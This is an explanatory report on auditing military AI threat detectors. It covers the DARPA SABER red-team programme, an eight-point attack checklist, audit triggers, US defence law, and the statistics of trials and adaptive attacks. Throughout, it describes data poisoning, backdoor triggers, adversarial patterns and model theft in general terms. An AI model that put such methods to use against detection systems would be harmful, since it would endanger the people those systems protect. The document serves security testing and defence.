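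Analysts who check every alarm have a better chance of noticing the problem, because they would see confirmed threats fall from 18 to 8. But the count would also fall if there were fewer threats on the road. A commander who has been bombing supply trucks for a month may take the drop as proof that the campaign is working.

A second source of information can show the difference. Suppose scouts near the road independently note 10 military vehicles, and the detector reported 4 of them. The estimated detection rate is then

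vehicles found by both / vehicles found by the scouts = 4/10 = 40%.

With so few vehicles, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. If the scouts note 100 vehicles and the detector reported 40, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%. The estimate will be too high if the scouts and the detector both tend to find the same easy vehicles, but it is still better than the log, which gives no estimate. The U.S. Senate bill would require AI that supports lethal targeting to have logs good enough for later investigation before the Pentagon approves it. For a detector, those logs would have to include some of the original video, because a record of alarms alone cannot show what the detector missed.

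Incidents may also go unreported because an operator who overlooked a drone, or trusted a detector that did, expects punishment. Section 1501 addresses this with non-punitive reporting and protection for anyone who reports in good faith, including contractors, though this cannot help with misses that nobody notices. Brown and colleagues point out that a contractor would be safe only from penalties imposed "on the basis of that report alone", so the Pentagon could still act on anything else it learned afterwards. They also suggest that contractors might become more reluctant to show the government models that are still in development.

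These gaps would distort any national count. If there were 50 serious false alarms and 50 serious misses in a year, and people reported 80% of the false alarms but 10% of the misses, the count would show 40 false alarms and 5 misses. A reader might conclude that detectors raise too many alarms. Raising the threshold in response would cause more misses, few of which would appear in the next year's figures. If the Pentagon then got better at finding misses, the count would rise even if the detectors stayed the same.

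Even a highly visible failure may take a long time to explain. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the US military delayed its intelligence review of the strike in Minab. An investigation had begun in March, but its results were still unpublished at the time of that report. There would be far less pressure to explain why a detection system had missed a series of trucks.

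### Warning allies without informing the enemy

Allies often buy the same drones or train their detectors on similar data, so a weakness in one army's detector may exist in another's. Warning an ally could save it weeks of losses, but the warning could also reach the enemy, who would learn that a trick works or that the defender has discovered it.

Whether to warn an ally about a new pattern depends largely on whether the enemy already uses it. Suppose the pattern makes the ally miss 5 extra threats a day. The ally would take 30 days to notice by itself but only 3 with a warning, so the warning prevents 135 misses. Suppose also that a leak would prompt the enemy to switch to a fresh pattern, and that the two armies would together miss 100 more threats before they could retrain. Sharing is then worthwhile even if a leak is certain.

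Now suppose that only the defender's own testers have found the weakness, and that there is a 10% chance of the enemy finding it too. The expected number of misses prevented by sharing falls to 13.5. If a leak would still cause 100 misses, sharing is worthwhile only when the chance of a leak is below 13.5%. These figures are invented, but they show why a force should usually share quickly what the enemy is already doing and be more careful with weaknesses that only its own tests have revealed.

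An enemy who uses a trick may not know how well it works. Russian crews learn very little from strikes about whether stripes protect a truck. If a message leaked saying that the paint had cut detection by half, they would have reason to paint every truck they own. A warning to an ally can leave that figure out and still show the pattern, recommend a stopgap and give the incident a severity label. With an agreed meaning for "major", the ally would know how urgent the matter was without learning how badly the detector was failing. The ally could not check that judgement. Nor could it tell from the warning whether its own, slightly different detector had the same problem, but it could test the pattern on that detector to find out.

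Section 1501 calls for sharing lessons "as appropriate" and does not mention allies. Sharing is difficult even within a single force. One US command knew about Chinese balloons before another had adjusted its radar filters, and the analyst's 2019 observations about Minab never reached the targeting database.

Rivals have less reason to warn each other, but they share an interest in avoiding an accidental war. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article about the ship in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the Fudan University scholar Shen Yi argues that China and the United States could manage such risks together without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. The newspaper has an obvious interest in publicising an American mistake, but the proposal is sensible for false identifications, because a phone call about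 what a ship is carrying reveals nothing about either country's detectors. It would not work for misses, because neither country would tell the other which of its own ships and aircraft the other's detectors had missed.

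## What a security audit examines and when it is repeated

A security audit is a planned search for weaknesses that nobody has found yet, so allies cannot have warned each other about them. Examiners check the places where an enemy could attack a detector and compare what they find with criteria set in advance.

### How an audit differs from other checks

Suppose an army buys a detector that must find 90% of trucks. Before paying, it runs an acceptance test on a test range to see whether the detector meets that requirement. Once the detector is in service, continuous monitoring tracks its alarms and confidence scores for unusual changes. A red team tries to make the detector fail, as an enemy would. An audit is wider than these checks because auditors list the ways an enemy could make the detector fail, then find out which of these anyone has examined and what they found.

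Each of these checks can miss problems. An ordinary acceptance test doesn't involve an adversary. Monitoring relies largely on the detector's own records, which can look almost normal while the detector misses most threats. A red team may stop after finding one way in, which proves that a weakness exists but reveals little about the routes the team didn't try. An audit covers more, but it can become a paperwork exercise if the auditors only read documents and nobody tests the system by attacking it.

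The checks work best when the result of one prompts the next. If monitoring shows that detections have dropped in one sector, the army can order an audit. The auditors may find that nobody has tested the detector on trucks under netting, and ask a red team to do so. If the netting hides the trucks from the detector, the developers retrain it and add netted trucks to the acceptance test for the next version.

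Few people have all the skills that a red team needs. *AI Integrity* (2026), which recommends that the US government run red-team exercises at leading AI companies, observes that traditional cyber teams are good at breaking into networks but usually know little about attacking models. Machine-learning specialists understand the models but may lack the methods of a hostile state. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and neglect the people and systems around them. The paper covers chatbots and similar products, but a threat detector also depends on people and systems around its model, including analysts, sensors and data links.

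The Pentagon wants to automate part of this work. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that its Defense Innovation Unit asked companies in March 2026 for a system that would test new models continuously as they come out. The system would launch automated attacks, simulate failing networks and measure whether people working with AI do better than either alone. The request mentions "adversarial prompts", which are inputs designed to mislead language models, so it seems aimed mainly at chatbots and AI agents. Such a system could still run thousands of attacks on stored images overnight, but people would have to carry out physical tests, such as hanging a net over a truck.

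### Eight places to attack a detector

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has published a list of attacks that can serve as an auditor's checklist. The list appears in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing on a programme to develop red teams for battlefield AI. It marks eight points at which an enemy could attack such a system, from the physical scene to the deployed model. The briefing lists only the attacks, and the checks in the table follow from how detectors learn and fail.

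| Point | Attack | What an auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arranging the scene to poison future training data | Who controlled the objects in new training images, and whether an odd marking keeps appearing on one type of object |
| 2 | Interfering with the sensor | What the detector does under glare, jamming or a blocked lens, and whether it alerts the operator |
| 3 | Corrupting data between the sensor and storage | Whether the receiving computer can recognise a false sensor or altered data |
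| 4 | Entering the database to poison training data | Who can change images and labels, and whether a log records each change |
| 5 | Tampering with the model | Whether the model in service matches the one that testers approved, and where any ready-made parts came from |
| 6 | Degrading the live data that the model scores | How far the detection rate falls when images arrive blurred, late or incomplete |
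| 7 | Probing the system to learn about the model or its training data | What an outsider can infer from its behaviour, and what a captor could copy from the hardware |
| 8 | Showing the model a backdoor trigger or an adversarial pattern | How many threats it misses with a computed pattern, with a plain board of the same size and with neither |

Attacks at points 1 and 8 can use the same object at different times. In the earlier yellow-square example, painting the squares on farm trucks is an attack at point 1, and later painting them on launchers is an attack at point 8. Auditors are more likely to spot the trick in the training images than in the finished detector.

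Ukraine's acoustic network shows why points 2 and 3 need different checks. An enemy who played a recording of a drone beside a sensor would be attacking at point 2, and the defender could catch this by comparing that sensor's report with those of its neighbours. An enemy attacking at point 3 could imitate the sensor's identity and send false reports without making any sound. To prevent this, each sensor needs a secure way to prove its identity to the network.

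Data poisoning is the hardest attack to test for. *AI Integrity* says it is unclear how a red team should test for poisoned data in a large model's initial training. Detector developers face a similar problem when they start from a pretrained public model, because they cannot inspect the images used to train it.

Auditors also need to consider attacks in combination. DARPA uses the term "AI kill chain" for a series of steps that together make an AI system fail, such as stealing a model and then using it to design a pattern. In an invented case, an enemy has a 20% chance of stealing the model. A computed pattern defeats the detector half the time if the enemy has the model, and one time in 20 otherwise. The chance that the pattern works is then

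0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%.

Preventing the theft would reduce this to 5%. Retraining that halved the pattern's success for an enemy who has the model would reduce it only to 9%. An auditor who looked only at the pattern might recommend retraining, although protecting the model would help more.

The eight points leave out some risks to a threat detector. An insider could raise the threshold without touching the model, and decoys can overwhelm analysts while the model works as designed. An audit should therefore also cover who can change the threshold and how many alarms the analysts can check in an hour. A search for attacks will not reveal how the detector handles a weapon that nobody designed to fool it, so auditors should also test it on recordings of the newest enemy drones and vehicles.

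### SABER, the Pentagon's trial of AI red-teaming

DARPA launched SABER in March 2025 because the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown", according to its programme page, *SABER*. Most published attacks succeeded in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model. Bastian's briefing describes a six-phase process that the Pentagon already uses to test weapons against cyber attack, ending with an assessment by a red team, which acts as the enemy. The Pentagon had no equivalent process for attacks on AI, no guidelines for accrediting AI red teams and no test ground for them.

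The programme's hypothesis is that a red team equipped with the latest physical, cyber, electronic-warfare and AI attack techniques can assess battlefield systems more effectively than a team without them. Contractors develop the techniques and combine them into a toolkit. Other teams lend existing vehicles and drones. A government team plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the damage. Bastian, an army officer who manages the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that work on AI security had been "overly focused on the model".

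DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the call for bids, sets out a 24-month plan:

| Months | Stage | What the red team tries to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Preparation | Assemble tools and plan the exercises |
| 5–13 | Self-driving ground vehicles | Reduce the vehicle's average speed on the way to a goal |
| 14–22 | Drones with rotors | Make reconnaissance or strike missions fail |
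| 23–24 | Wrap-up | Write down the methods and pass on the tools |

Each exercise has four experiments of about a week each, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The ground vehicles will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, a laser scanner and radar, while the drones will probably carry only cameras, so the drone exercise is the better guide to detectors such as the Hornet's. If a ground vehicle slows down because it mistakes a bush for a rock, the error shows something about how its vision fails, but not whether it would miss a tank.

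The red team may attack any part of the system's AI, including the data and software that developers use to retrain it. It may not just take over a vehicle's steering, because that would test ordinary cyber security. The call for bids states that the red team will not receive passwords, backdoors or the model beforehand. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a more flexible plan, in which the organisers vary what the attackers know. The levels are white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box". The last presumably means that the attackers cannot even query the system. This variation could be the most useful part of SABER. If the red team did almost as well without the model as with it, armies could worry less about enemies copying the model from captured drones and more about attacks that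 don't require access to it, such as painted patterns that fool it.

DARPA scores the red team with a single figure:

effectiveness = 1 / (*w*₁*P* + *w*₂*T* + *w*₃*C*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, scaled from 0 to 1, and the weights add to 1. A higher score means a better attack. DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above its starting level by the last experiment of each exercise.

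An attack can score well even if it does little or no harm. If the three weights are equal, an attack that halves a vehicle's speed at half the maximum time and cost scores 2. The red team could reach the 40% target, a score of 2.8, by cutting time and cost to about 29% of their maximums, without slowing the vehicle any further. An attack that took almost no time or money and had no effect would score about 3. DARPA has left itself free to choose the weights, and it can avoid this problem by putting most of the weight on performance. With 80% of the weight on performance and the rest split equally, the attack with no effect scores only about 1.25, while the one that halves the vehicle's speed still scores 2. Bastian's briefing also calls the inverse of the score a proxy for security risk, but the inverse falls as attacks improve, so a low value would mean a high risk.

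The design also makes the hypothesis hard to test. The red team uses existing tools in the first experiment and the new ones in the next three. By the ninth month, the same people will also have spent weeks studying the same vehicle, and according to the FAQ, they will learn from each experiment. A higher score could come from the new tools, practice or both. A second team with the same practice and only the old tools would separate the two effects, but the published plan describes just one red team.

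According to its FAQ, SABER assesses weaknesses in military AI and does not develop defences, although press coverage has sometimes presented it as a way to defend these systems. The red team will share what it learns with the teams that lent the systems. Those teams may or may not retrain their models on data the red team has poisoned. DARPA promises to test poisoned data but does not guarantee that any particular batch will get into a model.

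SABER started later than planned. DARPA expected to begin in early November 2025, but SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates a contract with the defence company BAE Systems to 1 February 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) values the contract at $3.9 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24 months began with the BAE contract, the ground exercise should run until about February 2027, and the drones should follow.

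Neither DARPA nor its contractors appear to have published any results by early December 2026. They may never publish much, since the work involves secret information and DARPA must approve any publication.

Meanwhile the vehicles are getting closer to service. In October 2026 DARPA sent four self-driving vehicles across a range at Fort Knox, where they found simulated enemies on their own and a person approved any shot. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots* reports that the testers consider them ready to deploy. The vehicles belong to the RACER programme. In the SABER FAQ, a bidder assumes that RACER is the ground system under test, and DARPA's answer does not correct this. If the bidder was right, an army could be using these vehicles before anyone outside the programme learns how they performed against the red team.

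### What should trigger a new audit

SABER's organisers want more than "one-off verifications" of each system, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). An audit covers one version of a detector and assumes an enemy with certain knowledge, but the detector or the enemy's knowledge can change within weeks.

**A model update** is likely to be the most frequent trigger for a repeat audit, which is needed because retraining can create weaknesses as well as remove them. A force that retrains every few weeks cannot examine all eight points each time, so after a routine update auditors can check only the new training images, the identity of the model file and the detection rate for each type of threat. A new model design needs a full audit.

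**A new sensor or theatre** changes the data the model receives, so earlier test results may no longer apply even if the model stays the same. A new theatre may also involve a different enemy, with different vehicles and ways of hiding them.

**Captured equipment** can give the enemy white-box access to the model. Ukraine flies too many Hornets to hold an audit every time one goes missing, so a reasonable trigger for an audit is the first likely capture of each version. After that, the red team should have white-box access too, because the enemy may have it.

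**A newly published attack** may not work outdoors, as the trials of printed patterns showed. Auditors can first run it on stored images, which may take a day, and print it only if it works there. They shouldn't ignore such attacks, because NIST stresses that evaluations have to keep changing as real attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences.

A security incident shows that the last audit missed something, that nobody acted on its findings, or that the enemy has adapted since. The auditors should start with the route the enemy used, then check related detectors for the same weakness.

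**A date** catches changes that nobody notices, such as the theft of a model or a hidden backdoor. Suppose that audits take place every *T* months and that each has a chance *c* of finding a hidden problem. If the problem can begin at any time, it lasts on average

*T* × (1/*c* − 1/2) months

before an audit finds it. With a yearly audit that finds half of such problems, the average is 18 months. A quarterly audit of the same quality brings it down to four and a half months, and so does a monthly check that finds only one problem in five. Cheap, frequent checks can therefore match thorough, rare ones, but only if they vary. The formula treats each check as a fresh chance, and a check that looks in the same place every month will keep missing whatever is elsewhere.

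Dates matter most for the ordinary software around the model, such as the operating system, the database and the program that sends out updates. An attacker can use a flaw there to reach points 3 to 7 without knowing anything about machine learning. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that by mid-November, more than twice as many software flaws had been recorded in 2026 as in all of 2025, while the share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws has therefore roughly doubled too. A team that checked for new flaws once a month in 2025 would now have to check every two weeks to keep the number left open between checks from rising.

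The next table shows how these triggers might combine over a year for one truck detector on an attack drone. The events and working days are illustrative.

| When | Trigger | What the auditors do | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Date | Full audit of all eight points, with a week of field tests | 20 |
| Every two weeks | Date | Check supporting software for new flaws | 13 in total |
| March | Update to recognise striped trucks | Check the new images, the model file and the detection rate for each threat type | 3 |
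| April | Enemy captures a drone | Give the red team the model and repeat points 7 and 8 | 6 |
| June | New thermal camera | Examine points 2, 3, 6 and 8 for the new camera | 8 |
| August | New published attack | Run it on stored images, and print it only if it works | 2 |
| October | Incident: a convoy passes undetected | Search the original video, then trace the cause through all eight points | 6 |
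| November | Move to a snow-covered front | Repeat points 1, 6 and 8 in snow | 6 |

The work totals 64 days, of which the January audit takes 20, so a force that budgets only for a yearly audit would pay for less than a third of it. Nearly half of the days follow from events that could not have been scheduled, so the force needs auditors on call as well as a contract for one visit a year.

### What US law requires

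Three sections of the US defence policy act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deal with the security and testing of military AI, but none sets a schedule like the one above.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), archived by AGORA, gives the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for its AI. The policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The section lists threats such as stolen models, tampering and misleading prompts, but not painted or printed patterns, though a requirement to protect systems against "unauthorized manipulation" might cover them. The 180 days ended in mid-June 2026, and a report to Congress on existing practices and gaps was due by 31 August. Three weeks before that, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described the report as still owed. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has since delivered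 the report or issued the policy.

Section 1513 calls for a security framework for AI that the Pentagon buys. The framework is to cover poisoned data, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft and continuous monitoring, and to apply to training data and model parameters as well as finished products (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025)). The Pentagon must write the framework's practices into its contracts, which could give auditors access to points 4 and 5, often located inside a contractor's network. But the section gives priority to the most capable AI systems, so small detectors for cheap drones may come last. It sets no deadline for the framework, only for a progress report in June 2026.

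Congress wanted the framework to build on existing rules, including the Pentagon's cyber security certification for contractors. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI* (2026), a law firm's note, predicted that the certification would reach the entire defence industry. But in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the certification's second phase, due to start in November, and began a review to reduce the burden on companies. The framework may now have to wait for the review or reach contractors by another route.

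Section 1533 comes closest to requiring an audit. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) gives four deadlines:

- 1 June 2026 for a team drawn from across the Pentagon;
- 1 January 2027 for naming the organisations that will lead on each kind of AI use;
- 1 June 2027 for a standard method of assessment;
- 1 January 2028 for assessing every "major artificial intelligence system".

It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon set up the team on time. A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users in the Pentagon each year and is tied to an information system whose failure would do serious harm. The Maven Smart System would almost certainly qualify. A personnel system with 500 users might too, but a detector on thousands of drones would not if they had only 450 operators, even though it helps choose targets. The section requires only one round of assessments. The team could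 add repeat assessments, because the standard method must include "time periods for validating" models, but Congress left the intervals to the Pentagon.

### Who will do the work, and how fast

The Pentagon's AI office, which leads the assessment team, is already short of people with the right skills. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the congressional audit agency GAO, found that the office faces workforce and collaboration problems in overseeing the responsible use of AI. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, and GAO examined automatic target recognition among them. If 100 of the 378 counted as major, the Pentagon would have to assess about 14 a month between June 2027 and January 2028. In an earlier review, GAO had recommended that the Pentagon define which of its staff belong to the AI workforce, but the Pentagon had not finished doing so as of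 September 2025.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), section 1507 of the act bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain red teams that support operational tests unless it first sends Congress a certification. But the section does not give those teams machine-learning skills.

The Pentagon's leaders are mainly asking for speed. Courtney, in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, contrasts the new security rules with a January 2026 memorandum that requires "30-day AI Model Parity". According to the Pentagon's strategy, quoted by Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kraus thinks the assessments under section 1533 may be less cautious than the law's wording suggests.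 Fast approval also helps security when an update fixes a known weakness, but it does not justify skipping the check on where the new images came from.

The House's draft of the next defence act would go further. It reuses the section numbers 1512 and 1513 for new proposals. The new section 1512 aims to put AI systems on the Pentagon's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. It would require security tests, including simulated attacks, and a register of each system's versions and security status. The section excludes platforms that serve a single programme, so it would not apply to a detector built into one type of drone. It might cover a detection model on a shared platform such as Maven, but developers rarely release military detectors to the public, so the 30-day period might never start.

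Section 1513 of the draft, which matters more for detectors, would give the Pentagon a year to update its rules on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences the use of force. In its summary, the House Armed Services Committee promises "rapid revalidation", or rechecking, of such systems. The bill's text instead calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities following material changes to software, models, data, or operational context". It does not state that a changed model must pass a new test before it is put into use.

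Other clauses require testing in proportion to risk and periodic review of approved systems, so the Pentagon could still require a test for each kind of change. The four kinds of change in the text are close to the first two triggers above. If the Pentagon required those tests, the section would be the closest thing in US law to a rule on when to repeat an audit.

The same draft would also allow regional test centres in places with realistic threats and weather, which could help address the lack of test grounds that Bastian described. It would also add at least three weapon platforms to a trial of near-real-time cyber monitoring. Like the incident reporting programme, these proposals could still change or be dropped before the bill becomes law.

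Britain relies on a directive from its defence ministry instead of a yearly act. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dates from November 2024 and covers military AI from planning through use and maintenance. It makes designated senior officers responsible for applying it within their parts of the ministry. Officials can revise the directive without waiting for Parliament, which suits a fast-changing subject, but they can also loosen it without a vote.

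## What an audit result proves and how long it holds

When a detector finds every threat in its audit, its owner can justifiably call it secure only if the auditors ran enough trials, covered the conditions that matter and attacked as hard as a real enemy would, and if nothing relevant has changed since. An honest audit can fall short on any of these points.

### How many trials are enough

In a trial, testers show the detector one threat and record whether it raises an alarm. If the detector misses a share *p* of threats, and the trials are independent of one another, its chance of getting through *n* trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditors do not know *p*, but they can work out how large it could be before a clean result became implausible. By convention, "implausible" means a chance of 5%:

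(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* uses this formula to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a small medical trial has suffered. When *p* is small, the limit is about 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. To derive it, take natural logarithms, which gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05. The right side is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*.

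| Trials without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The true miss rate may be anywhere below the bound. A detector that misses 3% of threats would still get through 60 trials without a miss about 16% of the time. One miss in 60 trials raises the bound to 7.7%, and three misses raise it to 12.4%. A trial in which the sun was in the lens should still count, because the detector will also have to find enemies in those conditions.

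A clean result is weaker evidence if the developer made several attempts. If a developer submits five versions that each miss 5% of threats, the chance that at least one passes a 60-trial test without a miss, by luck, is about 21%. An auditor who sees only the version that passed will overstate the confidence that its miss rate is at most 5%.

Trials also have to be independent, and 60 video frames of one truck amount to little more than a single trial. The 13.3% bound that Shrestha and colleagues calculated for printed patterns had a milder form of this problem. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* measures how strongly results within a group are correlated. If a drone makes 12 flights, passes over five trucks on each flight, and *r* is 0.5, the 60 trials count as about 20 independent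 ones, and the bound is about 14%.

### Covering the conditions that matter

Suppose an army faces five types of threat, in four kinds of weather, with three kinds of attack. That makes 60 combinations, and testing each one 60 times takes 3,600 trials. If the auditors run only 60 trials, one for each combination, a clean result still gives an upper bound of about 5% on the failure rate for an even mix of all 60. For any one combination, however, the bound after a single clean trial is 95%.

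This matters because the enemy chooses how often the detector faces each combination. A detector that misses every launcher under netting in snow, and nothing else, has an average miss rate of only 1.7% across the 60 combinations. If auditors picked 60 trials at random, there would be about a 36% chance that none of them tested that combination.

Drug-safety specialists handle a similar problem by applying the rule of three to each age group and sex separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes this practice and notes that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, a combination with few trials gets a high bound even if the detector handles it perfectly, so a high bound may call for more trials rather than a repair.

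Even 3,600 trials are too few to be confident in all 60 bounds at once. If the detector missed 5% of threats in every combination, about three combinations would still show no misses by luck. To be 95% confident that all 60 bounds hold, the auditors would need about 140 trials without a miss in each combination, or more than 8,000 in total. Requiring zero misses would also reject good detectors, since one with a 1% miss rate would miss about 36 threats in 3,600 trials. Reporting a bound for each combination is more useful than passing or failing the detector as a whole.

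Kumar and Agarwal found that weather and attacks can reinforce each other, so testing them separately would save many trials but could miss their combined effect. They added ready-made adversarial patterns to photographs and measured how often the patterns fooled ten image classifiers. The patterns fooled ResNet-50, a common classifier, 7% of the time in clean images and 28–30% of the time when software also added random noise. For the smaller ResNet-18, the rate rose from 46% to about 78%. These models name the subject of a photograph and do not search a scene for threats, so the figures will differ for detectors. Even so, an auditor who tests the patterns only in clean images may greatly underestimate how often they work.

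Audit results also depend on viewing angle. When Zheng and colleagues photographed printed patterns on people, defences did worst when the camera was within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, with scores 30–50% lower than at other angles. An average over all angles would have hidden this. The test used 30 patterns and 540 frames, or 18 frames per pattern. Even a perfect result on 18 independent trials would leave an upper bound of about 15% on the failure rate, and those 18 frames were spread across different distances, angles and light levels.

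An army can reduce the cost by testing most combinations on stored or simulated images and saving field trials for the ones where the detector does worst. This works only if the detector has the same weak spots on those images as in the field, so the army should also field-test some combinations that looked safe.

### How hard the attacker tried

A detector can pass 3,600 trials against a fixed list of old attacks and fail against the first new one. Developers may have trained it on those attacks, and even if they did not, nobody designed the attacks to beat it. In an adaptive test, the attacker knows the defence and designs attacks to beat it.

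Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted. Seven of them worked by disrupting the calculation an attacker uses to find which small changes to an image would fool the classifier. Some defences added random alterations to the image, and others inserted a step with sudden jumps, so the calculation no longer gave useful results. The attack programs stalled, and the developers mistook this for evidence that the defences were strong.

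Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random alterations and replaced the awkward steps with smooth approximations. The classifier's accuracy then fell to 9% or less with six of the seven defences, and to 55% with the seventh. The other two defences, which trained the model on attacked images and did not depend on disrupting the calculation, kept accuracies of 47% and 15%.

The same work offers auditors some warning signs that an attack was too weak to prove anything:

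- an attacker with black-box access does better than one with white-box access;
- random changes succeed where computed ones fail;
- letting the attacker make larger changes does not raise the success rate.

By 2020 almost all developers of such defences were running their own adaptive tests. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, though the developers had tested nearly all of them this way. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Developers had often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. AI agents may since have weakened that conclusion, but a system that only replays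 a stored set of attacks, however large, still doesn't adapt them to the defence it is testing.

The trend has continued, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds in its review of this history that no defence yet combines practical robustness, proven guarantees and scalability. This is a reason for caution about two of the filters that held up in the adaptive tests by Zheng and colleagues. They did well because their complexity or randomness made the attacker's calculation difficult, much as the seven defences broken in 2018 had done. These two may be strong, or attackers may not have found a way round them yet. Two others look for features that make adversarial patterns effective in general, so an attacker who removes those features also weakens the pattern.

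*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) shows what successive tests can reveal about a detector. The researchers trained detectors to find cars in a street filmed from above, then pasted patterns onto the cars' roofs. Their defence, also called ARMOR, trains the detector on images with the background blacked out and patches of random noise on the cars. The table gives the detectors' average confidence that a car is present.

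| Test | Ordinary retraining | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Pattern computed against an older, undefended model | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Pattern computed against the detector under test | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| The same, with the strongest of five changes to the attack | – | 0.48 |

With the usual threshold of 0.50, ARMOR looks safe against the old pattern and the first adaptive attack. The average falls below the threshold only in the last row, after a small change in which the attacker started the calculation from a random pattern instead of one that had worked on the older model. Auditors who stopped one row earlier would have reached a different verdict. Wang and colleagues deserve credit for continuing, and an independent team might push the average lower.

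A detector can miss some cars even when its average score is above the threshold. In the first adaptive test, ARMOR's scores had a standard deviation of 0.20. If they followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the cars already scored below 0.50.

The choice of measure could mislead an auditor even more. Under the adaptive attack, the ordinarily retrained detector still had an average precision of 95%, although its average confidence was 0.14. Average precision depends on whether cars score higher than everything else in the image, and they did, but at a threshold of 0.50 the detector would have missed nearly all of them. An audit result therefore has to specify the threshold that the army will use. Lowering the threshold might recover most of the cars, though a busier scene would contain more objects that the detector could confuse with them.

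Here too, difficult conditions made an attack more effective. When software added random weather to the images, ARMOR's score under the adaptive attack fell from 0.62 to 0.54. In a physical test with printed patterns, ARMOR scored 0.75 and the ordinarily retrained detector 0.38, but the researchers printed only the pattern computed against the older model. ARMOR was also less confident about unmarked cars in video with motion blur, at 0.65 compared with 0.95 for the other detector.

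Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no pattern of a stated kind can defeat them, so auditors would not need to keep trying stronger attacks of that kind. Zheng and colleagues tested two such defences and found an average precision of about 70% with one pattern in the image, compared with 86–87% for the best filters without a guarantee. The guarantees also hold only up to a stated number and size of patterns, so they don't cover an enemy who paints a whole truck.

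Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that adaptive tests usually give the attacker more than a real attacker could get. They say that unlimited access to a model would itself be a sign of a larger security failure, and that an attacker who probes a working system thousands of times is easy to notice. They want testers to judge the whole system, including its passwords and monitoring. This is a good argument for a detector that runs on a guarded server, but a weaker one for a detector that flies over enemy territory, because an enemy who recovers a working model from a captured drone can probe it in private for months.

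A force can test its own detector at more than one level of attacker access, as DARPA plans to do in SABER, to find out how much protecting the model helps. A result that doesn't state the attacker's access can't show this.

Some attacks would take more trials to rule out than any audit could feasibly run. The National Academies call testing for every possible backdoor trigger "intractable". They recommend making backdoors hard to plant and monitoring the detector in use for signs of failure.

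### Noticing when a result has gone out of date

Detection equipment can stop meeting its requirements even if no enemy has studied it. The US airport security agency, TSA, certifies its explosives detectors before sending them to airports. GAO's *TSA Should Ensure Screening Technologies Continue to Meet Detection Requirements after Deployment* (2019) reports that officials tested a sample of machines already in airports in 2015 and 2016 and found that some no longer met the detection requirements. Staff had been calibrating the machines regularly, but calibration showed only that they were minimally working. These machines analyse chemicals and liquids, so their rate of decline is no guide to that of military detectors. But a military unit that checks only whether its detector switches on and raises alarms could also miss a decline in detection performance.

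An audit result goes out of date even sooner when there is an enemy. Suppose each month brings a 10% chance of an unnoticed change, such as a new disguise, that makes the result wrong. The chance that the result still holds is then 73% after three months, 53% after six and 28% after a year. Nobody knows the real monthly figure, so a force needs a way to notice the change when it happens.

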